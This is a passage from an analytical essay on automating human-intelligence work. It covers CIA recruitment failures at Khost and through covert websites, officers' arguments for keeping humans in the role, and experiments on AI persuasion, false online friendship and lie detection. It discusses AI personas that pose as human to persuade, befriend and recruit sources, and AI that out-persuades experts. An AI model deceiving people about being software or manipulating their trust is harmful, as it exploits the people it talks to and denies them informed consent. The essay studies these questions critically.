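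In January Panetta publicly rejected the charge of "poor tradecraft", according to the Christian Science Monitor's *CIA director defends agency after Afghanistan suicide blast*. But by October he accepted that the agency had not fully vetted Balawi or taken sufficient precautions. He blamed shortcomings in communications, documentation and management across several parts of the agency, and the determination to hurt al-Qaeda. He wrote that responsibility "cannot be assigned to any particular individual or group". RFE/RL's *CIA Says Bomber Not Fully Vetted* (2010) adds that nobody would be disciplined.

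So many people had taken part in the decision that none of them had to answer for it. The review also found an unclear chain of command, with branches of the agency competing to control the operation. SCSP's rule that every plan must name one responsible officer would have prevented that confusion, but the plan might well have named Jennifer Matthews, the chief of the base, who had little field experience and died in the explosion. Former colleagues argued bitterly over whether the review should single her out. She ran the base and its security, but she had not received the Jordanian's warning or chosen Balawi.

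Panetta approved 23 changes, including a counterintelligence cell inside the Counterterrorism Center to examine sources who promised a lot but carried a high risk. This meant people outside an operation would look for reasons to doubt it. He also promised to keep up the pace of operations against terrorists, though that pace had been part of the problem.

The full review remains secret, and Panetta acknowledged that key insights had died with the victims. In his summary he was describing his own agency, although two outsiders, the diplomat Thomas Pickering and the former CIA officer Charlie Allen, examined the work and agreed with its findings. Readers cannot tell from the summary whether the same habits had also led to successes. If the CIA had taken similar risks with twenty other sources and gained from most of them, its officers would have had some reason for their confidence in Balawi.

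### Hundreds of websites with the same flaw

At Khost, Americans bore most of the consequences. Around the same time, a faulty communications system exposed the CIA's sources, most of whom knew nothing about the risk.

When CIA officers start working with a new source, they often give him a temporary means of secret communication in case he turns out to be a double agent. Foreign Policy's *Botched CIA Communications System Helped Blow Cover of Chinese Agents* (2018) describes the one they used in China as an encrypted program that worked over the internet. Schectman and Sharafedin (2022), in an investigation for Reuters, found that elsewhere the system used simple websites the CIA had built about sport, beauty or entertainment. A source who typed a password into the search bar opened a hidden message window.

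One of those sources was Gholamreza Hosseini, an Iranian engineer who says he wrote to the CIA through its public website in 2007 and later gave it a map of the electricity supply to the nuclear site at Natanz. In August 2008 an officer showed him a Persian football site, Iraniangoals.com. Iranian agents arrested him at Tehran airport in late 2010, and he spent almost ten years in prison. Reuters could not confirm his work at Natanz, and the CIA declined to comment on his account.

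Former officers told Reuters that each site served only one spy, so that the loss of one would not expose the others. The way the CIA built the sites defeated this precaution. Anyone who right-clicked on Hosseini's page could read code containing the words "message" and "compose", and the search bar was labelled "password". Other sites had similar code. The agency had also bought hosting space in bulk, so many sites had consecutive internet addresses. A security service that caught one source could look up the neighbouring addresses, find similar code, and wait to see who visited.

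Researchers later showed how easy this was. In its *Statement on the fatal flaws* (2022), Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto started from a single site and used public archives to identify 885. The sites targeted at least 36 countries and were active at various times between 2004 and 2013. Reuters, which drew on the same lead researcher, reported more than 350. Citizen Lab thought a motivated amateur could have mapped the network while it was running.

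Yahoo News reported in 2018 that the failure led to the deaths of more than two dozen sources in China in 2011 and 2012, and to executions and imprisonment in Iran. Nobody outside these governments can tell which sources died because of the websites. Investigators also suspected a former CIA officer named Lee of betraying sources in China, though officials told Foreign Policy that he would not have known the identities of all the sources who were lost.

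A superior who approved Hosseini's recruitment would have seen a plan for one man and one website. Even an excellent file could have left out the danger, which came from what his site had in common with hundreds of others. The important decision came earlier, when someone chose to mass-produce the websites and give them to sources who had limited access or whom the agency had not fully vetted. The agency gave its most prized sources custom-made equipment. One former officer said the websites were for "a person viewed as not worth the investment of advanced tradecraft". An agency has good reason to keep its best equipment from a possible double agent. But Hosseini, who believed he had joined a team, did not know that he had the weaker protection, so he could not take it into account when he accepted the risk.

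### The contractor who says he warned them

John Reidy was a CIA contractor from January 2005 to January 2009 and helped to identify possible sources and run them. His story comes mainly from *Appeal to the External Review Panel* (Reidy, 2014), which he wrote to challenge the agency's handling of his complaints. Censors removed so much of it that the technical flaw does not appear. After the Yahoo News report, the National Security Archive (2018), a research group that publishes declassified documents, identified the failed communications system as the subject of his warnings.

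Reidy says that sources had started to break off contact without explanation and that some intelligence reports conflicted with others. He concluded that many operations were in danger and sent cables with at least 25 recommendations. Meanwhile, a CIA centre that ran the operations jointly with his division had gained the final say. He says the centre adopted none of his recommendations because the money, technology and officers were its own. It also insisted on putting the most damaging information in restricted files that few people could open.

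Restricting such files protects sources, since a list of compromised operations would be very useful to an enemy. It can also hide a mistake from the people who should correct it. Reidy believes the files were restricted to hide a mistake, but he can't prove it from the outside. His colleagues took their concerns to the counterintelligence office several times and learned that it lacked the resources to investigate.

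In 2010, after Reidy had left that office, former colleagues told him that the failure he had feared had affected more than 70 per cent of its operations. A task force looked into the losses the next year. Reidy says its members told his former boss that they would leave the early cables out of their report because the cables made it appear that senior managers had known. That November he arranged to speak to the House intelligence committee. Within days his employer dismissed him, saying he had a conflict of interest because he owned a company. He testified later that month.

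These allegations come from Reidy alone, in a document he wrote to win a case. He acknowledges that he had contract disputes with the same officials. Truthout reported that the CIA was ordered to reinvestigate his complaint of retaliation, which suggests that someone in authority took the complaint seriously but does not show that he was right. Former officials told Reuters that the agency was not fully aware of the failure until 2013. Reidy may be exaggerating how clear his warnings were, or the cables may have sat in restricted files that officials at the centre did not want to act on, and so never counted as something the agency knew.

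If he is right, someone at the CIA understood the danger, wrote it down and proposed remedies, but had no power to stop anything. The people with that power would have had to admit their own error to use it.

### Risk that falls on the source

Two of the other Iranians Reuters interviewed described decisions by case officers that did not involve faulty equipment. Mohammad Aghaei, a former member of a government militia, walked into the American consulate in Istanbul in 2011 and asked to speak to the CIA. An officer told him to go home, collect the names and telephone numbers of Iranian commanders, and bring them back to the consulate. A former official told Reuters that the CIA had learned from telephone intercepts a year earlier that Iranian operatives were watching the consulate. Iranian agents arrested Aghaei after his second visit, and he spent almost six years in prison.

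A retired CIA officer said a service might meet a source at a consulate because meeting elsewhere can require hours of walking around a city to shake off surveillance, and most volunteers turn out to be useless or hostile. Using the consulate saved time and protected the officer. All the added danger fell on Aghaei, who knew he was taking a risk but did not know anyone was watching the door. Reuters could not independently confirm his meetings there.

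The second man, a retired Iranian official, never agreed to spy. He went to the American embassy in Abu Dhabi about a visa, and a man who called himself Steve and said he was a consular officer offered to help. Steve gradually began asking about Iran's aviation and defence industries. The Iranian saw the danger and broke off contact, but a court in Iran later sentenced him to ten years. Reuters could not confirm his dealings with Steve. Five former officials did confirm that the CIA has used visa interviews in this way, and that applicants have often said enough to put themselves in prison before they realise whom they are talking to.

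An approval just before formal recruitment, like SCSP's checkpoint, would have come too late to protect him.

### What the agency rewards

In 2021 CIA leaders sent a series of internal cables warning that the agency had lost most of its network in Iran and that sloppy tradecraft was still endangering its work around the world. Schectman and Sharafedin cite the New York Times, which reported that the agency also criticised its officers for recruiting too quickly and paying too little attention to counterintelligence. The cables remain secret, and without the cases behind them, outsiders can't tell who approved the recruitments that went wrong, what those people had read, or how many sources the CIA ran safely over the same period. Leaders may also have dwelt on the worst examples to make officers more careful.

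Still, the Guatemala review had made much the same complaint in 1996. Reidy says his office counted street gossip as intelligence reporting because numbers were the measure of productivity. After Khost, Panetta said the mission itself might have clouded people's judgement. These accounts come from different decades and from people with different motives, so a few careless officers are unlikely to explain them all.

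Requiring a second officer's approval helps little if both officers benefit from approving the operation. In Guatemala, the approving officer was senior to the case officer, but the agency rewarded both for productive assets. Panetta's vetting cell was a better idea because its staff had a reason to look for problems. To be effective, such staff also need to hear warnings directly from the people who have them and be able to halt an operation that their colleagues badly want.

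AI could help with some of these problems. A simple search of old cables might have linked the assassination allegation to the Guatemalan station's request, and an automated test might have detected that the CIA's websites resembled one another. AI could not have found the Jordanian's warning in a file, because the officer who heard it had not passed it on. Software trained on successful recruitments will also favour the same cases that promotion panels did, unless someone defines success to include what happens to the source afterwards. Experiments can test whether officers would resist its recommendations.

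A digital case officer would be a shared system too. Suppose one model writes to Osman and thirty-nine others, using a different false identity for each. If the personas use the same phrases, write at the same hours or connect through neighbouring servers, a security service that unmasks one of them may be able to find the rest. An officer who reads only Osman's file will not see these patterns. The intelligence service running the model needs someone who checks what the forty conversations will have in common before the first message goes out, and who can stop all of them at once.

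## What intelligence officers say machines cannot do

People approved the sources in Guatemala and the meeting at Khost, so the quality of human judgement is not enough of a reason to keep software out of such decisions. Serving and former officers give other reasons, often without separating them. A retired case officer who hears that software will decide whether to recruit Osman, the invented accountant, might object, "You can't leave that to a machine." She may mean that the software can't tell whether he is frightened or lying. She may mean that Osman would refuse to risk prison for something that cannot be his friend. She may fear that an enemy could learn how the software picks people and plant bait for it. Or she may think nobody should allow it, however good the software is, because a person ought to answer for endangering him.

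These objections need different evidence. A trial might show that software judges people as well as officers do, but that would answer only the objection that it cannot. No trial could settle whether the practice is right. Sources' attitudes could change within a generation, since Osman's children may find it natural to confide in software. A service would have to check again for exploitable habits whenever either side changed its tools.

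### The value of one more spy

Mulligan makes the fullest argument from a practitioner. He thinks AI will make human sources more valuable, partly for economic reasons. Once, only governments with space programmes could photograph a missile factory from orbit. Now anyone can order commercial pictures with a resolution of about 30 centimetres and find free software to analyse them. He expects AI to make other technical collection similarly cheap, so good technical intelligence will give a country less of an advantage over its rivals. The advantage will come from what only a human source can supply, such as a leader's intentions, the contents of a computer with no outside connection, or the "off-switches" for advanced AI systems, which their designers would hide from the AI.

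Mulligan compares this to betting on horses in pools where gamblers compete only with each other. Experienced gamblers who could sense that a horse was slightly lame used to do best. In the 1980s, gamblers using data and statistical models began to beat them. Now every serious gambler has the models, and the odds already reflect them. Mulligan says the advantage increasingly comes from instinct again. He cites a source for the statisticians' profits but none for the return of instinct.

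He accepts that AI might one day produce better intelligence than people do, and that services might run fewer human sources. He argues only that an additional good source would still be very valuable.

His other reason for expecting sources to become more valuable is fabricated data. Suppose officials in Osman's ministry make a hundred calls a day that a foreign service would like to hear, and the ministry uses AI to add a thousand convincing fakes. The foreign service can intercept all 1,100 but can't tell which are real. Osman may know that the minister rang the factory on Tuesday, even without knowing what they said. With that information, the service can pick out the real call and learn what was said from the intercept.

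Mulligan admits that sources can use AI to lie too, but he doesn't expect fakes to overwhelm human reporting as they might overwhelm intercepts. That seems right while a service has few sources and its officers know them well. It would be a less safe assumption if digital case officers ran hundreds of sources, each of whom might have access to a language model.

Both arguments show why a service needs people like Osman, but not why a person must recruit him. His knowledge of the minister's calls would be just as useful if software had found and persuaded him. The same is true of the Aspen Institute essay's point that some secrets exist only in the minds of dictators and terrorists. "Human intelligence" covers both the source and the officer, so officers' arguments for the importance of sources can seem to justify their own jobs as well.

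### Routes, dead drops and silver tongues

Mulligan makes a stronger case for the officer's own judgment when it comes to planning movements. Before she meets Osman, a case officer follows a surveillance detection route, a long, roundabout journey meant to reveal anyone following her. AI could help plan it, much as it helps a business choose a site for a shop. But Osman's security service may have the same tools, use them to predict where a case officer would go, and wait there. Mulligan advises officers to use the software without trusting it entirely, and to apply "independent, idiosyncratic, human judgment" to sites and routes.

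The software's route might be better than the officer's by every ordinary measure and still be more dangerous, because an enemy who can reproduce it can exploit it. It is less clear whether the solution requires a human. A program could pick at random from a thousand acceptable routes, while an officer may keep returning to the same café. The officer's advantage would be knowing things the software doesn't, such as that the market on one street closes early during a religious festival.

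The same reasoning applies to choosing whom to recruit. SCSP expects rival services to search their own staff for the weaknesses that Western services use AI to find. A security service that did this well would know whom to watch, and could invent a disaffected accountant whom the AI would score highly. An officer who sometimes chose a person with a middling score, for her own reasons, would be harder to fool this way. This is a better argument for involving people in choosing targets than any general claim about intuition.

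Personal contact also helps to prove who sent a message. Mulligan writes that you can believe a friend who tells you in person that he needs money, but the same plea by email or telephone is more likely to be a scam. Spies have long used dead drops, hiding places where one person leaves something for another to collect. A properly executed drop gives the officer confidence that the information came from her asset and not from an AI impersonating him, though the asset may still be lying or mistaken.

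That confidence is about an agent's identity, not his loyalty. The man who got out of the car at Khost really was Balawi, but he was not loyal to the CIA. Similarly, a security service that had arrested Osman could make him fill the drop as usual.

Mulligan extends the point with a small model of communication. Diane has a belief about whether an attack will come tomorrow, and someone tells her something relevant. Part of the message reflects the truth and part is pure persuasion, but she receives only the two combined. The better the speaker is at tailoring words to her, the less she can tell whether she is responding to the evidence or to the speaker's skill, so she should change her mind less. Mulligan concludes that as AI-tailored persuasion spreads, it may be rational to trust all communication less unless it is in person.

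Osman could reason like Diane. A stranger who writes to him online and shares his exact grievance might be a sympathiser, a swindler, a machine or his own security service. SCSP cites a survey in which more than a third of respondents knew someone an AI chatbot had approached in a scam. An officer who meets Osman in person at least shows him that somebody else is taking a risk. That is a firmer basis than friendship for the claim that sources will not accept a machine. But Mulligan also suggests that officers take prompts through an earpiece, and if they do, Osman has to be wary of tailored persuasion in person too.

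### What Mulligan would hand over

Mulligan writes that the leading AI models already rival people at persuasion in specific, bounded settings, and he does not see it as a skill only humans have. He wants case officers to have an AI adviser, and he also imagines a brain implant that would suggest lines of dialogue to them, as a video game does. He expects software to help test sources, including by checking their faces for signs of lying, though he thinks it would do worse in the field than in the laboratory.

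He is less specific about what he reserves for people. In Defense One's *AI may revive old-school tradecraft even as it transforms intelligence work*, he calls the agent and the case officer a team in a difficult and sometimes dangerous relationship, and says the work will need "a real, essential human element" for the foreseeable future. He doesn't say which decisions require it.

Mulligan's boldest concession is the "AI officer" for walk-ins. Case officers now meet dangerous volunteers for fear of losing a great source, and the system would spare them some of those meetings. He thinks current technology could identify some of the problem cases, and staff from outside the intelligence service would then send them away. Better systems might detect volunteers sent as bait. At the least, he says, the results would help case officers decide whether a meeting was worth the risk.

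This is among the easier uses of AI to defend. The volunteer has already decided to come, so the software need not befriend him and can tell him that it is software. The proposal still delegates a decision about recruitment, because the software could turn Osman away at the embassy door. He would then leave past any cameras at the entrance, having told a machine his name and ministry, and an officer might never learn that he came. Rules that require a signature before a recruitment don't prevent a mistaken rejection. If an officer read the transcript before Osman was turned away, the station would keep most of the benefit, because she could read it without showing her face.

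A hostile service could also probe the system by sending ten volunteers with different stories and noting which of them got to meet an officer. The station would need to vary its questions and sometimes let an officer meet someone the software had rated poorly.

### The human bond

The most quoted case for the human officer comes from a speech that Richard Moore, then head of MI6, gave in Prague (*Speech by Sir Richard Moore, head of SIS, 19 July 2023*). Moore said there would always be an "extraordinary bond that allows one person genuinely to confide in another", straight after conceding that digital tools may come to predict human behaviour better than humans can. So he thinks that confiding requires another person, however well machines understand people.

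Moore told the story of ECCLESIASTIC, a woman who penetrated German intelligence in Lisbon in 1944. Generations of MI6 officers helped look after her in retirement, and when she died, just past her hundredth birthday, he had her ashes brought home. His successor, Metreweli (2025), described in *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 15 December 2025* meeting a foreign agent who had taken extraordinary risks for decades. Asked why, the agent replied, "Your values. Your integrity and respect."

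The chiefs chose these cases because they are moving. Someone who felt used, or who went to prison, would not appear in such a speech. The stories are also as much about an institution as about a friendship, since the officers who visited ECCLESIASTIC kept changing while the service went on honouring its debt. Moore may well have believed everything he said about the bond, but he also had a practical reason to stress it, because he was recruiting. In the same speech he invited Russians appalled by the invasion of Ukraine to work with MI6 and promised that their secrets would be safe. Telling them that software might answer would have undermined that invitation.

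SCSP repeats his line, so the two should count as one source on this point. It goes further in its own words, saying that building the trust needed to make someone betray a country is a process "that an algorithm cannot perform". Yet SCSP also describes what technology might allow without other limits, and in that scenario the AI notices hesitation, simulates warmth and leaves the target feeling that he has found an understanding friend. SCSP may mean that software could produce the feeling of trust without deserving it. If so, it is arguing that an algorithm shouldn't perform the process, even though it could.

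The human-machine team proposed in SCSP's workshops divides the work in a similar way. AI would handle the mass of data and the initial outreach, while officers would make the finer judgements, look after the relationship with the asset and oversee the most dangerous operations. SCSP adds that assets may distrust heavy reliance on technology, and that a person risking his life may need direct contact that encrypted apps can't provide. This is the plainest statement of the claim that sources won't accept a machine, but it is a guess, because SCSP presents no interviews with assets, whose answers would matter more than those of their handlers.

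### What the CIA's leaders would keep

In April 2026, Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said the agency would ensure "human beings are the ones making key decisions", according to Simple News Channel's blog post *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026). The Decoder reports the same commitment in different words. Ellis was talking about AI that helps produce intelligence analysis, though his promise could seem to cover recruitment too. He doesn't define "key decisions" in either account.

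In the same speech, Ellis predicted that the CIA would treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner" within a decade, according to Government Executive. He also said the agency "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to constrain its use of AI. He named no company, but Anthropic, an American AI developer, had recently refused to loosen its limits for the Pentagon on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Ellis evidently wants to keep people in charge, with the agency deciding where.

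Lakshmi Raman, who directs AI at the CIA, would leave critical decisions and risk assessments to people. GovCIO Media & Research's *CIA’s Future Relies on Human-AI Collaboration, CAIO Says* quotes her question about automation: "who is taking on the risk or deciding the intent and making the decisions?" Her position matters more now that the agency's AI strategy directly supports intelligence collection, covert action and counterintelligence as well as analysis, as she explained in the same outlet's *CIA Adds Fourth Pillar to AI Strategy, CAIO Says*.

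The director, Ratcliffe, may share Metreweli's conviction, but he appears to have borrowed her wording. In June 2026 he told his audience that only people can decide which path to follow, a sentence she had spoken six months earlier. His line about officers becoming as comfortable with code as with human sources also closely follows hers.

They also spoke similarly about risk. Metreweli promised "calculated risks" where the prize was significant and the national interest clear. In a speech largely about buying and adopting new technology, Ratcliffe said the CIA couldn't wait for a risk-free approach to it. Experimenting is sensible when a failure wastes money or an analyst's time. But if the experiment is an AI persona writing to Osman, he would suffer most of the harm from a failure, and he has not agreed to take part.

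The Pentagon may offer a precedent. Insurance Journal cites a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon's revised principles on choosing battle targets envisage AI starting an action while humans monitor it. Previously, humans took the first step. An intelligence service could likewise let AI send first messages while humans monitor it, and still say that people made its key decisions.

Delegating analysis to AI is a poor guide to what a service should delegate in source work. Martin's article on delegation deals with analysis and counts the recruitment of sources as collection. A service could let AI summarise all of Osman's reports without deciding who may recruit him.

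The two do meet when software drafts the case for a recruitment. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that analysts may give AI-generated assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative. A senior officer reading a fluent, software-drafted file on Osman faces the same danger.

### The case for automating more

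After surveying start-ups that sell AI for intelligence work, the columnist David Ignatius wrote, "Human spies in the field will become rare." A short version of Mulligan's argument in The Cipher Brief quotes this forecast to dispute it. A good argument for Ignatius's view concerns the safety of the source.

According to *Intelligence in a Transparent World*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a security service with one picture of a suspected case officer meeting an asset could use AI to trace the officer's movements over the past ten years and identify the people seen with her. A senior CIA technology officer said in 2018 that in many places local services no longer needed to follow the agency's officers to know where they were. SCSP adds that cameras now film the whole of a surveillance detection route, and that leaving a phone at home can itself attract attention. On this view, the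 lunch that builds the bond also gets Osman arrested. Cameras could not expose an AI persona in this way because it has no face to match.

SCSP also argues from scale, and imagines a system that plans and carries out a recruitment "with minimal human input", like a self-driving car given a destination. Aaron Brown, who co-wrote the report, has experience running sources. Intel at the Edge's *Can AIs Be Good Spies?* introduces him as a former CIA case officer.

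Others want to speed up the whole system. *Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025), also in the CIA's journal, proposes replacing the traditional sequence of collection, analysis and distribution with an exchange in which all three happen at once. If this were applied to work with sources, an analyst's question about the missiles might reach Osman within minutes. An officer's approval could then become the slowest step, which would give people a reason to remove it.

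Mulligan agrees that surveillance is a growing problem for spies, but he thinks it has limits. He doubts that any system could pick out one paper cup with a memory card glued inside from the scores that people drop in any city every day. A security service could, however, inspect every cup that a known intelligence officer drops, so he wants more officers who work without official cover, and stricter protection of their identities. Online contact leaves traces too, so whether Osman is safer meeting over lunch or communicating online depends on which his government watches more closely. Neither side publishes figures on arrests by method of contact, which only the services could count.

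Even if contacting Osman online is safer than meeting him, a human can still make the decisions about him when someone or something else does the talking. An officer in Virginia can read his messages, refuse the recruitment or forbid a dangerous task without exposing herself to surveillance cameras in his city. The demand for speed challenges her role more directly, but that argument is strongest for routine questions and weak for a decision that a service has spent months preparing.

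All of these witnesses have a stake in the question. Case officers have a profession to defend, agency heads need recruits and budgets, and SCSP wanted the agencies to adopt AI and drew on people from the AI industry. Their experience still counts, especially when they concede something against their interest, as Moore did about prediction and Mulligan did about persuasion. But none of them reports a trial that compared officers with software on the same cases. A service could run part of such a trial from its archives by giving officers and software the early files on old sources, with the outcomes removed, and asking which sources were bait. The service would learn little about the people its officers had turned away, because nobody found out whether they were bait.

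## Experiments on AI persuasion, trust and lie detection

No published trial seems to have tested case officers against AI. But researchers have tested AI against debaters, charity fundraisers and trained university staff, and the results bear on the officers' claim that a machine cannot do the interpersonal part of the job. Persuading Osman, winning his trust over months and noticing when he lies are separate skills, and AI is better at some than at others.

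### Fourteen minutes with a debating champion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 6,923 paid online participants. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body where several of them work, supported the research.

In three of the experiments, each participant rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with either a person or a leading AI model, and rated it again. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows how much further each group of human persuaders moved participants' ratings than the non-political chat did.

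| Human persuaders | Number | Points gained over the neutral chat | AI's lead in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

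The debaters, four of whom were world champions, chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They still lost, and Hackenburg and colleagues found no individual in the first two experiments whose estimated effect exceeded the AI's average.

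The AI's advantage seems to have come from the volume of text it produced. A debater typically took 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Under these limits, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of such claims correlated closely with how far people's views moved.

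A digital case officer that pretends to be human has to give up most of the speed and volume that made the AI superior. Osman would not believe for long in a friend from the trade business who answered every message instantly with 294 words. The AI's tie with elite debaters is therefore a better guide to what such a persona could do than its lead. Even a tie is evidence against the view that persuasion needs a person, and software could hold dozens of these conversations at once.

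In 71 per cent of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and the AI beat them by 6 points. This gives little support to a case officer who might object that debaters are the wrong comparison because she persuades by listening. But these were short conversations between strangers about public policy, and the persuaders were describing their own methods. An officer who has had lunch with Osman for eight months knows things about him that no one could learn in a 14-minute conversation.

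She could also use her voice and face. Hackenburg and colleagues say people may do better or worse in speech or in person, where rapport and standing may matter more. They also cite recent studies in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text.

Another of their results bears on whether Osman could give informed consent. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 is a perfect match). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of mind. If an AI wrongly assured Osman that his ministry did not keep its door records, he might find this as convincing as the truth. Someone at the service would have to check what the software told him about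 the danger he was in, since he probably couldn't.

### A pound for charity

People can agree with a stranger without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment tested whether they would donate money. After about ten minutes of text chat, 2,888 participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Some had chatted with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, others with Claude Opus 4.6, and a comparison group with an AI about a neutral subject.

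The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the comparison group, and the AI by 21.3 pence. The 14.7 pence gap is fairly certain, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence. The claim that the AI was more than three times as effective is less certain, because the canvassers' own effect could plausibly have been from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The AI increased the share of people who gave anything by only 6 percentage points more than the canvassers did, so much of its advantage came from larger gifts. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to.

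In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the participants. Among the 2,782 who answered again about policy, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. When the donors received another pound, about four and a half months after the first, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave. The researchers had preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up, though the decline is too large to be a quirk of the analysis.

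Someone who regrets a donation has lost a few pence, but if Osman is persuaded on Tuesday, photographs the ledger on Friday and is no longer convinced by spring, he cannot take the photographs back. An intelligence service would keep talking to him, and steady contact might maintain or strengthen his conviction. Hackenburg and colleagues tested single conversations and name repeated ones as a subject for further research.

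### Seven days with two strangers

Trust takes longer than ten minutes to build, and the best evidence on it comes from research into fraud. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examines scams in which criminals befriend people online for weeks before asking them to invest. In the experiment, volunteers texted two partners for at least 15 minutes a day each over seven days. The volunteers believed that both partners were people, but one was an AI system built on models that are now old, and the other was a university staff member with six hours' training. Both partners aimed to build a platonic friendship.

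Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. Their overall trust score was higher for the AI (p = 0.007, meaning a gap this large would arise less than 1% of the time if people trusted the two equally). The difference was clearest for emotional trust and felt connection. The AI also scored higher on reliability, but chance could explain that difference.

On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About ten of the 22 volunteers (46 per cent) installed the AI's app, and about four (18 per cent) installed the human's. If three of those who installed only the AI's app had installed only the human's instead, the numbers would have been equal. The partners also gave different reasons and recommended different apps. The AI recommended a productivity tool and the human a puzzle game, and some volunteers may have preferred the productivity tool.

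The human partners were not much like case officers either. They did this as part of their normal work, while the AI had no other tasks. Volunteers sent the AI between 70 and 80 per cent of all their messages. One called it a very good listener, and another called its company "almost addictive". A case officer with a real interest in Osman would presumably try harder than a university employee, but she would also have to sleep, handle other sources and work a cover job.

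The experiment shows that software can sustain a false friendship for a week with people who have agreed to chat every day, but it is weak evidence that software does this better than a skilled person. Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations. Although the gangs have no scruples about automation, the insiders said that senior human operators still handle the most important step, the final request for money, because it takes improvisation and a mistake can waste weeks of work.

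### When people learn that the warmth came from a machine

Neither team told participants beforehand that they might be confiding in software, so they gave the high empathy ratings to what they believed, or may have believed, was a human. A service that wanted Osman's honest consent would need to know how his trust changes when he learns that he has been confiding in software.

Labelling a message as AI-written does not seem to make it less persuasive, according to earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues. Sympathy may work differently. Osman can judge whether his ministry wastes money without knowing who raised the subject. But when a friend asks after his son, he is comforted partly because someone with other things to do remembered the boy, and that part of the comfort disappears if no person did.

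Several volunteers in the week-long experiment had briefly suspected the AI, but it persuaded them to drop their suspicions. After the researchers revealed that one partner was software, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one, probably helped by hindsight. One wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." Gressel and colleagues measured trust only before the reveal, so they have no figure for how much of it remained afterwards.

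A better test would tell half the volunteers on the fourth day and compare how the two halves responded to the request on the seventh. If trust survived, a service would lose little by telling Osman before the pitch. If trust collapsed, his agreement would have depended on a lie about who was asking, which is an even stronger reason to tell him.

### Where the 98 per cent comes from

Officers also claim to sense when a source is lying. Mulligan cites a system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98 per cent accuracy, though he doubts it would do so well in the field. Yuan, Shao and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Deception detection based on micro-expression and feature selection methods*. Their software measures facial muscle movements, gaze, head position and microexpressions (involuntary expressions that last a fraction of a second). It was 98.07 per cent accurate on a collection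 of "real-life" videos and 98.23 per cent accurate on one called MU3D.

Both collections are small, and their recording conditions were very different from those of espionage. For MU3D, 80 people each recorded four clips of about 45 seconds, describing someone they liked and someone they disliked, once honestly and once pretending the opposite. The "real-life" collection is evidently the set of courtroom videos often used in this field. Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *SVC 2026*, describe it as 121 clips of 56 defendants and witnesses, labelled as lies or truths according to how the cases ended. An innocent defendant's denial would therefore be labelled a lie if the jury convicted him.

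Another weakness of the courtroom clips is that some speakers must appear more than once, because there are about twice as many clips as people. A guilty defendant's clips will tend to share the same label, so software that has learned his face from one clip can label another correctly without detecting lies. How much this inflates a score depends on whether the testers excluded all of a person's clips from the training data before testing the software on him.

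Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenLie*, show how far performance can drop on other material. Their program scored 93 per cent on the courtroom clips. They held out one clip at a time for testing, so other clips of the same speaker could remain in the training data, and they report that a component for ignoring the speaker's identity was especially important on this collection. On two larger collections, with 193 and 76 people, the program scored 63 and 64 per cent. Most of the clips in both were truthful, so labelling every clip truthful would have scored about 60 per cent on one and 65 on the other.

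In 2026, Zhu and colleagues organised a harder test, a contest in which teams trained their software on four collections of recordings and then applied it to unfamiliar ones. Eighteen teams submitted results. The winner scored 71 per cent and the runner-up 58 per cent, but the runner-up's other scores suggest that its software gave nearly every clip the same answer.

Some evidence points the other way. Ngo (2021), in *Identity Unbiased Deception Detection by 2D to 3D Face Reconstruction*, cleaned up the courtroom collection, tested programs only on people they had not seen in training, and reported that a new method still did better than professional experts. The human standard is also low, since Zhang and colleagues put human accuracy at about 54 per cent, barely better than chance. The contest's winner would comfortably exceed that if it were as accurate on new faces.

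The theory behind face-reading is also disputed. Yuan and colleagues found that microexpressions were important to their program's success. But the idea that microexpressions reveal lies goes back to an experiment in which nursing students either described a pleasant film honestly or hid their feelings about a film of burns and amputations. According to *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication*, untrained observers could not tell the honest students from the others, and the researchers brought in microexpressions afterwards to explain their results. A program could still find useful patterns in faces without that theory. *Deception detection with machine learning*, a review of 81 papers, reports accuracies of up to 97 per cent for facial cues, but results varied very widely between studies.

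*DecepGPT* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes perhaps the closest match to Osman's case, a collection of clips from a television game show in four countries. In each round, one contestant really has a certain profession and two pretend to have it, much as a dangle pretends to be a disaffected official. However, the clips average less than four seconds, and a contestant who fails loses only a game.

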